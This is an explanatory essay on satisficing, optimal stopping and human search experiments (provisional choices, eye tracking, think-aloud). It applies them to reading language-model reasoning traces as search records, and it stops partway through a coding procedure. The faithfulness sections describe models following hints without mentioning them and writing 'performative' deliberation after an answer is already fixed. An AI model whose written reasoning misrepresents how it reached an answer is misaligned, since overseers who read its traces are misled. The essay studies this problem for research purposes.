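# Reasoning traces as evidence of how language models search among options and when they stop

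## Why a final choice does not show how an agent searched

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before it gives its answer. When a model has to pick one of several options, its trace often reads like a search in which the model names an option, weighs it, moves on to another and eventually settles. Taken at face value, the trace would show which options the model examined, in what order, and what made it stop. Economists and psychologists have long asked the same questions about people, and they can infer very little from the final choice alone.

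### Satisficing

Much of this work starts from Herbert Simon, who doubted that people choose the way the economic theory of his time assumed, with every option in view and a complete ranking of outcomes. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a chooser who sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines the alternatives one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. For example, a homeowner who receives offers one after another and has settled on an acceptable price takes the first offer that is high enough, without waiting for a better one. Simon estimated that sixteen moves of middle-game chess allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations, but that a player who looks for a good move instead of the best one may need to examine fewer than 100.

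Satisficing is the usual name for examining options one at a time and stopping at the first that meets a set standard. A maximizer examines every option and takes the best. The reservation level is the value at or above which a searcher stops (Simon, borrowing from psychology, wrote of an "aspiration level"). If no option reaches that level, the satisficer in most versions of the model goes back and takes the best one it saw.

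The standard need not be arbitrary. Dean (2017), in *Search and Satisficing*, a set of lecture slides, derives it from the cost of looking. Suppose each further look costs $k$, and the searcher knows the distribution $f$ of values and can return to anything already seen. Another look is worthwhile as long as the improvement it can expect to bring is at least $k$. That expected improvement shrinks as the best value found so far rises, so there is one value $u^*$ at which the two balance:

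$$k = \int_{u^*}^{\infty} (u - u^*)\, f(u)\, du$$

The searcher should stop on finding an option worth more than the reservation level $u^*$ and otherwise continue. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 20 and each look reduces the payoff by 2.5, the reservation level is 10. The level falls as this reduction grows and rises as values become more spread out, but it does not depend on the number of options. All this assumes that the searcher learns nothing new about $f$ while searching. Simon instead let the standard rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are not.

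### One choice, three explanations

Suppose an agent chooses among five options, listed in the order A = 6, B = 11, C = 9, D = 14, E = 7. Each number is the option's value to the agent, which takes some effort to work out. The agent picks B. D was worth 3 more, so the agent did not maximize flawlessly, but its choice is consistent with at least three other explanations.

A satisficer with a reservation level of 10 that reads from the top rejects A and stops at B without looking at D. A maximizer that examined all five options would also pick B if it miscalculated the value of D, say as 4. A satisficer with the same reservation level that started in the middle of the list would reject C, move up to B and stop.

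| Agent | Options examined, in order | Provisional favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer reading from the top | A, B | A, then B |
| Maximizer who miscalculates D | A, B, C, D, E | A, then B |
| Satisficer starting in the middle | C, B | C, then B |

For the satisficer reading from the top, the choice does not determine the reservation level, since any level above 6 and up to 11 would produce it. The miscalculating maximizer is also a plausible alternative. In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Caplin, Dean and Martin had to consider a model of full search with calculation errors for their human subjects, and they rejected it partly because of how those subjects' provisional choices changed.

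Much of the ambiguity arises because an agent may examine only some of the available options, called its consideration set. Its choice of B from the five options shows that B looked better to it than D only if it examined D. *Choice by iterative search* (Masatlioglu and Nakajima, 2013) describes an extreme case in which an agent that considers only its starting point will "choose" that option even if it is the worst available.

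### Why more choices do not help

Suppose an observer sees what the agent chooses from every possible menu drawn from A, B, C, D and E, but again does not see the search. A satisficer who always reads from the top with a reservation level of 10 takes B whenever it is available, and D when D is available but B is not. When neither is available, it looks through the whole menu and takes the best option, choosing C before E and E before A. A maximizer who ranks the options B, D, C, E, A would make exactly the same choices. An observer who does not know the true values therefore has no reason to suspect satisficing, and one who does know them can attribute the preference for B over D to a stable misjudgement of D.

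If the search order can change from one choice to the next, a satisficing model can fit any set of choices, so choices alone cannot rule it out. Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from “Neuroeconomic” Data*, give the simplest case, in which someone picks x over y on one occasion and y over x on another, perhaps because they never noticed x the second time. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, proved the general result for choices that vary at random. Their proof sets the reservation level below the value of every option, so that the agent takes whatever it meets first, and sets the probability of meeting an option first equal to the frequency with which the agent chose it. The model then treats an agent that picks B 70 percent of the time and E the other 30 percent as a satisficer that meets B first 70 percent of the time and E first the other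 30 percent.

Restricting the search order makes satisficing refutable. Aguiar and colleagues assume that every option has some chance of coming first in every menu, and that the agent is never indifferent between two options. An option at or above the reservation level must then appear among the choices from every menu that contains it, and choices can vary only among such options. An agent that sometimes picks B and sometimes C when offered both, but never picks B once A is added, violates this prediction. Cho data that satisfy the prediction still do not identify satisficing because, as Aguiar and colleagues point out, a maximizer that sees every option, is indifferent among its top options and breaks ties at random would produce the same data.

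Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They treat the options as a list, either physical or made up of options that come to mind one after another, and ask what an observer who cannot see the order could infer. Their satisficer takes the last option, not the best, when nothing is good enough. Taken together, the options it would pick across all possible orderings satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard consistency test for maximizing. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon’s bounded rationality*, suggest that unclear testable implications may be one reason mainstream economists took so long to build on Simon's paper.

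Caplin and Dean defend collecting data on the search process against an argument by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. According to that argument, if two models predict different choices, choice data will separate them, and if they predict the same choices, an economist has no interest in separating them. Caplin and Dean accept this as a fair challenge to anyone who collects other data, but answer that the range of possible models and environments is bewilderingly large and that process data narrow it down efficiently. The example of the five options supports their answer. The satisficer who reads from the top and the maximizer who miscalculates choose the same option from the list as it stands, but they choose different options if someone moves D to the top.

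An AI agent that stops at a "good enough" option may miss a better one further down the list, so whoever arranges the list can influence which option it takes. Salant proved in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* that any choice rule simpler than maximizing shows framing effects, meaning that how the options are presented can change the choice.

### Search data and choice-process data

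Researchers have therefore turned to two richer kinds of data. Search data record which options someone examined and in what order; a shopper's browsing history is one source. Choice-process data record which option someone provisionally chose at each moment before the final choice. Dean imagines following a customer around a stereo shop and repeatedly asking which stereo they would pick if they had to choose now. Ordinary data give $C(A)$, the choice from menu $A$, while choice-process data give $C(A, t)$, the choice after thinking for time $t$.

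A switch between provisional choices is evidence of preference. A customer who switches from one stereo to another has seen both, so ignorance of the first cannot explain the switch. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, use provisional choices this way to distinguish preferring an option from being unaware of a better one.

The table above shows a limitation of each kind of data. The satisficer reading from the top and the miscalculating maximizer have the same provisional favourites, A and then B. The maximizer goes on to look at C, D and E, but it never changes its mind, so the sequence of favourites does not show that it kept searching (a long delay after B might). Caplin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that people may examine options that they never select. Search data would distinguish the two agents, but would not show what the maximizer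 took D to be worth when it examined it.

### Three records of one decision

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed at a task), to write a long trace before answering. The trace may contain calculations, comparisons between options, second thoughts, abandoned approaches and a statement of the choice. It therefore appears to provide both search data and choice-process data without extra work for the experimenter. With the five options, the model might go through A and B in its trace, write that B clears 10, and stop.

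A customer cannot judge a stereo they have not looked at, but a model has processed the whole list of options in the prompt before it writes a word. It can therefore take account of D without mentioning it. Mention order, the order in which options first appear in the trace, also need not match the order of any processing inside the network.

What helps is that the text is only one of several records a researcher can take. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, took three at the same points of the same traces, using multiple-choice questions with four possible answers:

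- The text so far. A second language model, acting as a monitor, reads the trace up to a given point and reports which answer it has committed to, or "N/A" if the text does not yet settle the matter. The "N/A" option discourages the monitor from simply solving the question itself.
- The answer on interruption. The researchers cut the trace at that point and prompt the same model to answer at once, which yields a forced answer and a probability for each of the four choices. Forced answers at successive points make up an answer trajectory.
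- The activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. A probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose, predicts the model's eventual answer from them.

The answer trajectory is the closest equivalent to choice-process data, since it records the model's answer to Dean's question at each step. Research on shoppers has no everyday counterpart to the probe; brain scanning is probably the closest. The three records can disagree. Halfway through a trace on the five options, the text might still present C as a candidate while the forced answer and the probe's prediction are both already B. Whether to call the search ongoing or finished at that point depends on which record one trusts.

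### What faithfulness means

Using a reasoning trace as a record of the search assumes that the trace is faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging individual traces, uses a similar definition. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between the movement of information through the model's internal states and the gradual expression of that information in text, which may omit or distort part of it. In some experiments, models follow a hint without mentioning it, which shows that traces can be unfaithful.

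The word covers several different properties, however. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, distinguish temporal, logical and causal faithfulness.

Temporal faithfulness concerns whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable. If the forced answer is B from the first line onward, three paragraphs comparing B with C and E are performative reasoning, meaning text that reads as deliberation although the answer is settled. Parekh and Goyal place the commitment point at the first cut where the forced answer is correct. For studying choice, a more useful commitment point is the first cut after which the forced answer no longer changes. If the forced answers run A, D, B, B and the correct answer is D, the model commits at the second cut by Parekh and Goyal's definition but settles on B at the third.

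A text is logically faithful if its premises entail the answer. "I need at least 10, A is 6, B is 11, so I take the first that qualifies, B" meets this standard, but "D is worth the most, so B" does not. Parekh and Goyal note that logical faithfulness is independent of timing, since a valid proof can include a long restatement after the answer is settled, and a short invalid proof can be temporally faithful. Logical faithfulness also has little bearing on search, because a model could reach B by some other route and then write a valid argument for it.

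A trace is causally faithful if its visible steps drove the computation, and this is the property that matters most for reading a trace as a search. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out a closely related requirement, that the prompt should influence the answer only through the written reasoning. One test is necessity, or whether changing the text changes the answer. If "B is 11" is changed to "B is 8" in the trace, a model that relies on its text should continue down the list. If it still answers B, it may be taking the value straight from the prompt, or it may instead have noticed the error and corrected it.

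Even a trace that passes this test may not mean what it appears to mean. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites the view that a trace is best understood as an "externalized computational state" rather than a message to a reader. On that view, the model could depend on every line of its trace, as a person depends on scratch paper, and a reader could still be wrong to take "next I consider C" as a report of the next step in the search.

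## Human experiments that record provisional choices and eye movements

Provisional choices rule out many more accounts of how someone searched than final choices do, since final choices are compatible with almost any account. Caplin and Dean worked out exactly which sequences of provisional choices could come from sequential search, in which a person examines options one at a time and always holds the best one found so far. They did the same for sequential search in which the person also stops once an option reaches a reservation level.

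### Conditions for sequential search and a reservation level

Let $M$ be the menu and $S_M(t)$ the set of options that the person has examined by time $t$. This set can grow but never shrink, because the model assumes that people remember what they have seen. Under sequential search, the provisional choice at time $t$ is the best option in the set according to some fixed utility function $u$:

$$C(M,t) = \arg\max_{x \in S_M(t)} u(x)$$

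The observer sees only the provisional choices, but can infer a preference from each switch. Caplin and Dean proved that the data fit sequential search if and only if these preferences never form a cycle. Someone who moves from A to B and back to A violates this condition, as does someone who moves from A to B when only those two are on offer but from B to A when C is on offer as well. The theory allows a person to hold several options at once, which counts as indifference, and a cycle made up entirely of indifferences does not violate the condition. If the observer knows what each option is worth, the condition is that each new provisional choice must be worth at least as much as the one before.

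If someone searches until an option meets their reservation level, any option they hold and then replace with another must fall below that level. If they later end up with that same option in a different menu, they must have examined everything in that menu and found nothing better.

Suppose a person offered A and B provisionally chooses A and then switches to B, but ends with A when offered A, B and C. Sequential search permits this, since they may never have noticed B in the larger menu, but satisficing does not. Switching away from A the first time shows that A is below the reservation level, so a satisficer who ends with A the second time must have examined every option, including B, and would have chosen B over A. The data fit satisficing if the preferences inferred from switches, combined with those inferred from final choices of this kind, contain no cycles. The test depends on both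 parts of the stopping rule. "Stop at the first good-enough option" adds no testable restriction by itself, because one can suppose that no option is good enough. "Examine everything if nothing is good enough" adds none by itself either, because one can suppose that every option is good enough.

The theory is less informative about search order, because a person's switches between provisional choices confirm only that they examined the options they chose. An observer learns more about the order when the person switches more often.

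### An experiment with sums as options

To test these conditions, Caplin, Dean and Martin needed options that they could rank immediately but that subjects would have to work to evaluate. They used dollar amounts written as strings of additions and subtractions, such as seven plus three minus two. They spelled the sums out in words because their subjects, undergraduates at New York University, made almost no mistakes with plain numbers. Each sum had either three or seven operations, and each set contained 10, 20 or 40 options. They drew the values from an exponential distribution with a mean of about \$4 and a cap of \$35, and showed subjects a graph of it beforehand. Neither the first term of a sum nor its largest term gave any indication of the total.

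Every round began with the subject holding an option worth \$0. They could click on a different option whenever they liked, for up to 120 seconds. The computer recorded the option they held at a random moment, which it disclosed only after the round, and two of these recorded choices determined their pay. Early moments were more likely than late ones. A subject who pressed the submit button early kept their current option for the remaining time. The sensible policy was therefore to hold the best option found so far at every moment, and in a survey afterwards 58 of the 76 subjects replied directly that they had always done so. (Cutting off a language model's reasoning to get a forced answer is the counterpart of this random interruption.)

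In rounds that subjects ended by pressing submit, they failed to find the best option 11 percent of the time when there were 10 simple sums and 81 percent of the time when there were 40 complicated ones. The provisional choices help show whether they had misjudged the best option or never reached it.

Caplin and colleagues used the Houtman-Maks index, which is the largest share of observations that fit a condition after removing as few violations as possible. If a subject holds options worth \$4, \$9, \$7 and \$12 in turn, dropping the \$7 leaves a rising sequence, so three of the four observations fit and the index is 0.75. Almost 70 percent of subjects scored above 0.9. For each subject, the researchers also simulated 1,000 people who switched at random the same number of times, and 68 of the 76 subjects scored higher than 95 percent of their simulated counterparts. The test has some power,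 because subjects switched at least once after leaving the \$0 option in 67 percent of rounds.

The index hardly varied with the size of the set. It stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 for simple sums and between 0.82 and 0.86 for complicated ones, even though people missed the best option much more often as sets grew. People choosing from large sets still recognised better options when they reached them, which suggests that they missed the best one mainly because they never reached it.

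Caplin and colleagues also fitted the rival explanation, in which subjects examine every option but miscalculate. To account for the final choices among 40 simple sums, the errors needed a standard deviation of \$3.54, nearly as much as the average option was worth. With errors fitted this way, the model still predicted that subjects would miss the best of 40 complicated sums only 44 percent of the time, when they actually missed it 81 percent of the time. It also predicted more switches to worse options than subjects made. These results are good evidence against complete search with errors, but they don't rule out partial search with some errors. Subjects did make some errors, since they sometimes lost a large amount when they switched to a worse option.

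### Where subjects stopped

To estimate reservation levels, the researchers treated each provisional choice as a decision to stop or go on. They assumed that everyone in the same treatment had the same reservation level $\bar{v}$, and that it varied a little from one decision to the next, by a random amount with a standard deviation of \$1. The probability of stopping with an option worth $v$ is then

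$$P(\text{stop} \mid v) = \Phi(v - \bar{v})$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is a probit model. An option exactly at the reservation level gives a 50 percent chance of stopping, and one worth \$2 more gives about 98 percent. The estimates below come from the 68 subjects who passed the test for sequential search. The last two columns give the share of decisions that obey the estimated rule, meaning that the subject went on when below the level and stopped when above it.

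| Options in the set | Level, 3 operations | Level, 7 operations | Share explained, 3 operations | Share explained, 7 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | \$9.54 | \$6.36 | 90% | 81% |
| 20 | \$11.18 | \$9.95 | 87% | 78% |
| 40 | \$15.54 | \$10.84 | 82% | 78% |

Overall, the rule accounts for about 86 percent of decisions with simple sums and about 78 percent with complicated ones, compared with the 50 percent expected from stopping at random. Six of the 68 subjects followed the rule less than half the time, but leaving them out barely changed the estimates.

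A fixed time limit, after which people take the best option they have found, explains the data much less well, because when subjects stopped depended on what they had found. Subjects whose first selection was valuable stopped quickly, and those who switched most often took much longer. In general, no cutoff time separated the decisions to stop from the decisions to continue.

The study's weak point is its criterion for when a search had stopped. The researchers counted a subject as stopping if the subject made no further selection, pressed submit, and was not already holding the best option in the set. They excluded subjects who held the best option because those subjects could have kept looking without finding a reason to switch. But a subject who held a \$12 option, worked through five more sums and found nothing better would still count as having stopped at \$12 if the set contained a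 better option. So would the miscalculating maximizer in the earlier example. Provisional choices therefore tend to make subjects seem to stop sooner than they did, and the case for satisficing depends partly on separate evidence against the alternative that subjects searched every option but made errors.

### The order of search

As a round went on, subjects tended to select options further down the screen. Caplin and colleagues compared each subject with simulated random orders and classified 53 percent as searching from top to bottom. These subjects were less likely to find the best option when it was lower on the screen, while its position made no significant difference for the others.

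A single selection reveals much more when the subject is known to read from the top, because someone who selects the tenth option should already have examined the first nine. The researchers checked whether the option these subjects selected was better than everything above it. It was in about 92 percent of cases when the options were simple sums, but in only about 58 percent when the sums were complicated, so even people who generally worked downwards seem to have skipped or skimmed some options.

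In a further experiment, 21 subjects chose from sets of 20 sums that ranged from one to nine operations. Many subjects went from short sums to long ones, and some did this while also moving down the screen. Caplin and Dean (2010) report in *Enhanced Choice Experiments* that when the best option was a short sum at the bottom, people who searched from the top found it less often than people who started with the short sums. Those who searched from the top found it more often when it was a long sum near the top. Caplin and Dean write that without the provisional choices, a researcher would have learned "very little, and much of it wrong."

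### Optimal stopping and the effect of interruption

Recording choices at a random moment changes the incentive to search. An option found after 90 seconds is worth less to a subject if the computer has probably recorded their choice already. Caplin and colleagues proved a theorem that covers both this case and ordinary choice. Let $\kappa$ be the cost of working on an option for one period, $q$ the probability that a period's work reveals its value, and $J(t)$ the probability that searching from time $t$ onwards can still affect the outcome. The optimal reservation level $u_R(t)$ solves

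$$\int_{u_R(t)}^{\infty} \bigl(z - u_R(t)\bigr)\, dF(z) = \frac{\kappa}{q\,J(t)}$$

where $F$ is the distribution of values. This is the earlier equation for the reservation level with a different cost of looking, $\kappa/(q\,J(t))$. In ordinary choice $J(t)$ is always 1 and the level is constant. Under random interruption $J(t)$ falls as time passes, which raises the effective cost, so the level should start to fall and should always be below the one for ordinary choice.

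For the distribution in this experiment, if we ignore the cap, the left side equals $4e^{-u_R/4}$. If learning an option's value takes 33 cents' worth of effort on average, the level is about \$10 when further search is certain to count and about \$7.20 when there is only an even chance that it will. As before, the number of options doesn't affect the level.

Subjects followed this theory only in part. Their reservation levels were lower for complicated sums, as one would expect if those take more effort to evaluate. In a separate experiment with ordinary choice, 22 subjects were paid only for their final selection, but many still clicked on options along the way, which let the researchers estimate reservation levels there too. The levels were lower under random interruption in four of the six treatments, but significantly so in only two. Caplin and colleagues found no sign that levels fell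 during a round. The data contradicted 24 percent of the comparisons between options implied by a constant level, and 32 percent of those implied by a falling level.

The interruptions made people's choices moderately worse, so the method affects the behavior it measures. On average, people missed the best option 33.7 percent of the time in ordinary choice, 39.5 percent when a two-minute limit was added, and 43.6 percent under random interruption. The time limit accounts for some of the increase, and the changed incentive seems to account for the rest.

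Reservation levels rose with the size of the set, which is the clearest conflict with the theorem. For simple sums the estimate went from \$9.54 with 10 options to \$15.54 with 40. These figures are consistent with optimal stopping only if evaluating a sum cost about four and a half times as much in the small set as in the large one, but the sums were equally hard. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may search too much in large sets, or may be following a rule of thumb from everyday life, where looking at more of a large range also teaches them what is available. The second suggestion is close to Simon's view of satisficing as a rule that works tolerably well in many settings.

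Part of the rise may also come from how the researchers identified stopping. A subject with a fixed level of \$10 would find nothing good enough in over 40 percent of sets of 10, but in under 4 percent of sets of 40. The subject would then examine every option, and if they miscalculated the best one, the researchers would record a decision to stop below \$10. Such errors would lower the estimates mainly in small sets. They are unlikely to explain the whole difference, since levels also rose between 20 and 40 options, but the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

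### Eye tracking

An eye tracker directly records which options a person looks at, including those they never select. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked the eyes of 41 Caltech students who had not eaten for three hours. The students first rated 70 snacks from −5 to 5. They then chose from pictures of 4, 9 or 16 snacks, with three seconds for each choice. At the end, they could eat the snack they had picked in one randomly selected round, but they lost \$3 if they had missed the deadline in that round.

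The researchers compared three stopping rules. Under the first, a person looks at as many snacks as time allows and takes the best. Under the second, called satisficing, a person stops at the first snack that is good enough. Under the third, a hybrid, the chance of stopping rises gradually with both the time spent and the value of the best snack seen so far.

If people satisfice, their chance of stopping should jump from near zero while they look at snacks below their reservation level to near 100 percent once they reach one above it. Reutskaja and colleagues found a gradual rise, and the chance never exceeded 50 percent, even for the most highly rated snacks and even when at least a second remained. Differences between people's standards could smooth out a jump in pooled data, but they could not easily explain why people so often kept looking after seeing a snack they had rated at the top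 of the scale. A rule of searching until time runs out also failed to explain the data, because the chance of stopping climbed steadily with the number of snacks seen; the hybrid rule fitted best.

The apparent conflict with the experiment with sums may partly reflect how much effort it takes to examine another option. People spent about a third of a second on each snack, whereas a sum of seven operations takes real work. When looking takes so little effort, even an optimal searcher should have a high reservation level. The methods also detect different things, since an eye tracker registers a glance at a second snack after a good first one, but a record of provisional choices misses that glance unless the person switches. This may partly explain why the stopping rule looked so neat in the first experiment. Caplin and colleagues' probit model also allows some randomness around the reservation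 level, so it doesn't require a perfectly sharp jump.

Eye tracking also distinguishes failing to look at the best option from seeing it but not choosing it. Subjects saw 3.3 snacks on average when there were 4 and only 5.5 when there were 16. They chose the best snack they had seen 76 percent of the time in sets of 4, 73 percent in sets of 9 and 69 percent in sets of 16. Forgetting seems to account for many of the remaining errors. Subjects chose the best snack 83 percent of the time if it was the last new one they had looked at, but only 37.6 percent of the time if they had looked at four others since. From final choices alone, researchers could not tell whether a subject had forgotten a snack or never seen it.

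The order in which people looked at the snacks depended heavily on the layout and very little on how much they liked them. In sets of 9, people looked first at the central snack about 95 percent of the time, partly because they had to stare at a cross in the middle of the screen beforehand. They also chose the central snack about 60 percent more often than average. Reutskaja and colleagues scored each choice on a scale from 0 percent for an average snack in the set to 100 percent for the best. Choices scored 91 percent when the best snacks happened to be where a person tended to look, and 30 percent when the worst snacks were there.

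Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe (2012), in *A Satisficing Choice Model*, reached a conclusion more favourable to Simon. They also tracked eye movements, in a visual conjoint experiment, a marketing technique in which people choose among displayed products whose features the researchers vary. In their model, a product is satisfactory only if it passes a test on each relevant feature, so a low price cannot make up for a poor brand. The data strongly supported the satisficing stopping rule, and the model predicted choices not used to fit it better than a multinomial logit model did. The logit model is a standard model that has no search order and lets strengths compensate for weaknesses, so Reutskaja's hybrid rule would be a harder comparison. Stüttgen and colleagues also found that people's evaluations of products influenced where they searched next. The snack experiment found almost no such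 influence, possibly because three seconds was too short for it to develop.

### Information behind boxes

Mouselab is an older and simpler method. It hides each piece of information behind a box on a screen, which the subject must open to read, so the computer can log what they read and in what order. Its strength is that a person cannot use information from a box they never opened. Reutskaja and colleagues describe how Colin Camerer, Eric Johnson and others applied this to bargaining games in which players make alternating offers. In game theory, players are assumed to work backwards from the final round, but in many trials subjects never opened the boxes that showed how much money would be left if the first offer failed, so they cannot have been doing that calculation.

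Researchers can also use the boxes to see whether people examine options one at a time. John Payne, James Bettman and Johnson found that people with few options tended to read everything about one option before turning to the next. With many options, they tended to compare all of them on one feature, then on another. Caplin and Dean, whose conditions concern search through whole options, acknowledge that their model may describe feature-by-feature comparison poorly. Mouselab has a drawback, since opening boxes takes effort and is an odd way to read. Reutskaja and colleagues consider eye tracking less intrusive, especially for complex displays.

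de Lara and Dean (2024), in *Rational Choice Overload*, combined hidden information with the sums from the earlier experiment. Their 621 online subjects could keep a default option worth 6 points or press a button to uncover up to 20 others, one at a time, in an order that the researchers had fixed. In the main treatment, all the options in a set came from either a good distribution or a bad one, and subjects knew this but did not know which. An optimal searcher should then lower their standard after a run of poor options, because the rest are probably poor too. Subjects did stop sooner after discouraging values, as well as after finding something better than the default. When the researchers told a second group that there was only one distribution, so that there was nothing to learn, this response to discouraging values became much weaker. People's standards thus seem to move during a search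 when there is a reason for them to, as Simon had suggested, and a single fixed level is best seen as an approximation for cases where people know the distribution.

### The last option examined

Researchers who know the order of search can test a prediction of satisficing that provisional choices cannot test fully. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, states that the chosen option should be the last one examined, unless the person examined all of them. Otherwise, a satisficer has no reason to return to an earlier option. Dean adds that the best value seen so far should predict whether the search continues. Neither prediction holds for someone who decides in advance to examine, say, three options and take the best.

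The test exempts complete searches, so a maximizer can never fail it, even one that picks B after miscalculating D. An agent can fail it only if it leaves some options unexamined. For example, an agent that examines A, B and C, returns to B and never looks at D or E is not satisficing with any fixed level.

Dean tried the test on browsing records of people who bought books online, from a dataset covering 152,000 users. He grouped the sellers into four stores, treated the visits in the week before each purchase as the search, and assumed that the buyer wanted one particular book at a low price. Both predictions failed, because some buyers went back to a store they had visited earlier, and the prices they had seen did not affect whether they went on looking. A model in which buyers decide in advance how many stores to visit fitted better, though Dean warns that the data have little power to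 tell the models apart. He also had to estimate prices at the other stores from their most recent sales, so some prices in the analysis may differ from those the buyers saw.

Reutskaja's subjects chose by pressing a key while looking at the snack they wanted, so the last snack they looked at was always the one they chose, whatever rule they followed. The prediction should therefore be tested on the last *new* snack they looked at before any second looks. Second looks are hard to interpret because a person may be returning to a snack they have already settled on, or may have forgotten where it was.

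Records of looking also have a more basic limitation, because people can look at an option without evaluating it, as Dean points out about websites. In the experiment with hidden sums, de Lara and Dean treat the uncovered options as an upper bound on those that subjects evaluated. They added a delay of about three seconds after each one to discourage people from uncovering everything first and calculating later. Even so, in about a fifth of the larger sets that contained something better than the default, subjects uncovered a better option and still kept the default. They may have got the sum wrong or never worked it out.

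Caplin and colleagues suggest recording provisional choices together with eye movements or opened boxes, since a switch shows that the person evaluated an option, and the other records reveal options that never led to a switch. If someone whose provisional choice was B looked at D and kept B, the combined record would show this, but not whether the person worked out that D equals 4 or only glanced at its first few words.

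## Coding which options the written reasoning considers, and in what order

In the think-aloud method, people voice their thoughts while they work on a task, and psychologists analyse the transcript. A subject who says "D comes to four", for example, has almost certainly worked out D and not just glanced at it. This is the human method closest to reading a model's reasoning trace, and psychologists have argued for decades about when to trust it.

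### When spoken thoughts are good evidence

The standard defence of the method is Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can reliably report what they are attending to as they speak, because that information is in short-term memory. They also distinguished three levels of report by how much extra work each takes. At Level 1, people speak words or numbers they already have in mind. At Level 2, they put something non-verbal, such as a mental image, into words. At Level 3, they do more, such as picking out one kind of thought to mention or working out the reason for an action. Ericsson and Simon concluded that speaking changes how people think only if the instructions make them attend to something they would otherwise have ignored. Experimenters should therefore collect reports during the task and not ask for explanations.

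Even then, Ericsson and Simon treated reports as data for a theory to explain, like response times or eye movements, without assuming that the reports described the process accurately. Someone could easily claim to have used subgoals to solve a problem without having done so. It is much harder to explain how they could name particular subgoals that fit the other evidence without having used them. Similarly, "D is 14" is good evidence that someone evaluated D, but "I compared all five" is weak evidence of a full search.

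Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one experiment they reviewed, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat, but was actually a fake sound that stayed steady whenever a snake appeared. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were meaningless, but their answers about how frightened they were of snakes showed no sign of the change. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own behaviour with general theories about what causes what. Such explanations are correct when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible.

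Ericsson and Simon replied that this evidence comes from asking people afterwards, often about influences they had never attended to, so they had to infer an answer instead of remembering one. This answers the objection for remarks such as "A is six", but not for "I stopped because B was good enough", which is a claim about a cause even if someone makes it during the task. A study of satisficing should therefore take the order of search from the transcript and infer the stopping rule from that order rather than from the person's own description of it.

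Later experiments support the distinction between reports made during a task and reports made afterwards, but they also suggest that thinking aloud can affect how well people do the task. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested four tasks and found substantial forgetting or fabrication in the reports made afterwards on all four. Thinking aloud during the task changed people's accuracy on two of them, simple addition and a choice between two gambles. This complicates the study of search, since the experiments with sums as options combine addition with choice.

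*Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour. In the paper's own experiment with arithmetic puzzles, people who thought aloud took an average of 125 seconds per puzzle and solved 49 percent of them, while people who did not took 118 seconds and solved 53 percent. The difference in success rate fell just short of statistical significance, and both groups found the same puzzles hard.

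### How a model's trace differs from thinking aloud

A trace meets the condition about timing because the model writes it before giving its answer, though the answer may already be settled by then. Whether it meets the condition about explanations depends partly on the prompt. A model given only the options and a request to choose isn't told to justify its choice, but one that must explain why it rejects each option produces something like a Level 3 report.

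The method's other assumptions do not carry over well to models. A person can attend to only a little at a time, so what they say is a fair guide to what they are working on, but a model can process options it is not writing about. Speech is also supposed to be a by-product of thinking, whereas a model's text becomes input to everything it writes next. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) responds to the education researcher Peter Smagorinsky, who held that putting thoughts into speech takes thinking to "a new level of articulation". His claim describes a reasoning model fairly well, whether or not it is right about people.

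If an option's value takes several steps to work out, and the model cannot do them reliably without writing them down, the written steps are the evaluation itself, not a report of it. A coder can therefore learn more from a trace about when the model examined each option if the options are hard to evaluate. If the model can read the values straight off the prompt, it could evaluate an option without writing the evaluation down.

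Another difference is that people's reasoning tends to become much less coherent when they get a problem wrong, while a model's trace can stay coherent. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud with 450 traces from 15 models on the same 30 problems. These ranged from word problems with a definite answer to open-ended cases, such as what to do about a conflict with several sides, and none needed expert knowledge. The language model GPT-4.1 scored every text from 0 to 2 on each of 28 features of reasoning. After an adjustment for length, logical coherence averaged 1.81 in people's correct attempts and 1.02 in their incorrect ones. For models, it averaged 1.94 in correct attempts and less than 0.2 lower in incorrect ones.

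The models' traces also scored 67 percent higher than people's on step-by-step organisation. An orderly progression from A to B to C may therefore reflect how models write more than how they search. Part of the gap may arise because people leave well-practised steps unsaid, as Li, Kargupta and colleagues point out.

In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) found the same tidiness when they asked GPT-4.1 to continue 630 remarks that ten students had made while solving chemistry problems. After one student's remark, "Two atoms", the model wrote a complete worked solution. Its continuations stuck much more closely to the preceding text than the students' own next remarks did. Because the model was imitating a student, this is only indirect evidence about the traces a model writes when it solves a problem itself.

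### A coding procedure

To turn a trace into search data, a researcher needs rules for marking what happens to each option. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Split the trace into units of about a sentence, and divide any sentence that deals with two options in turn.
2. Mark which options each unit names and whether it is the first to name them.
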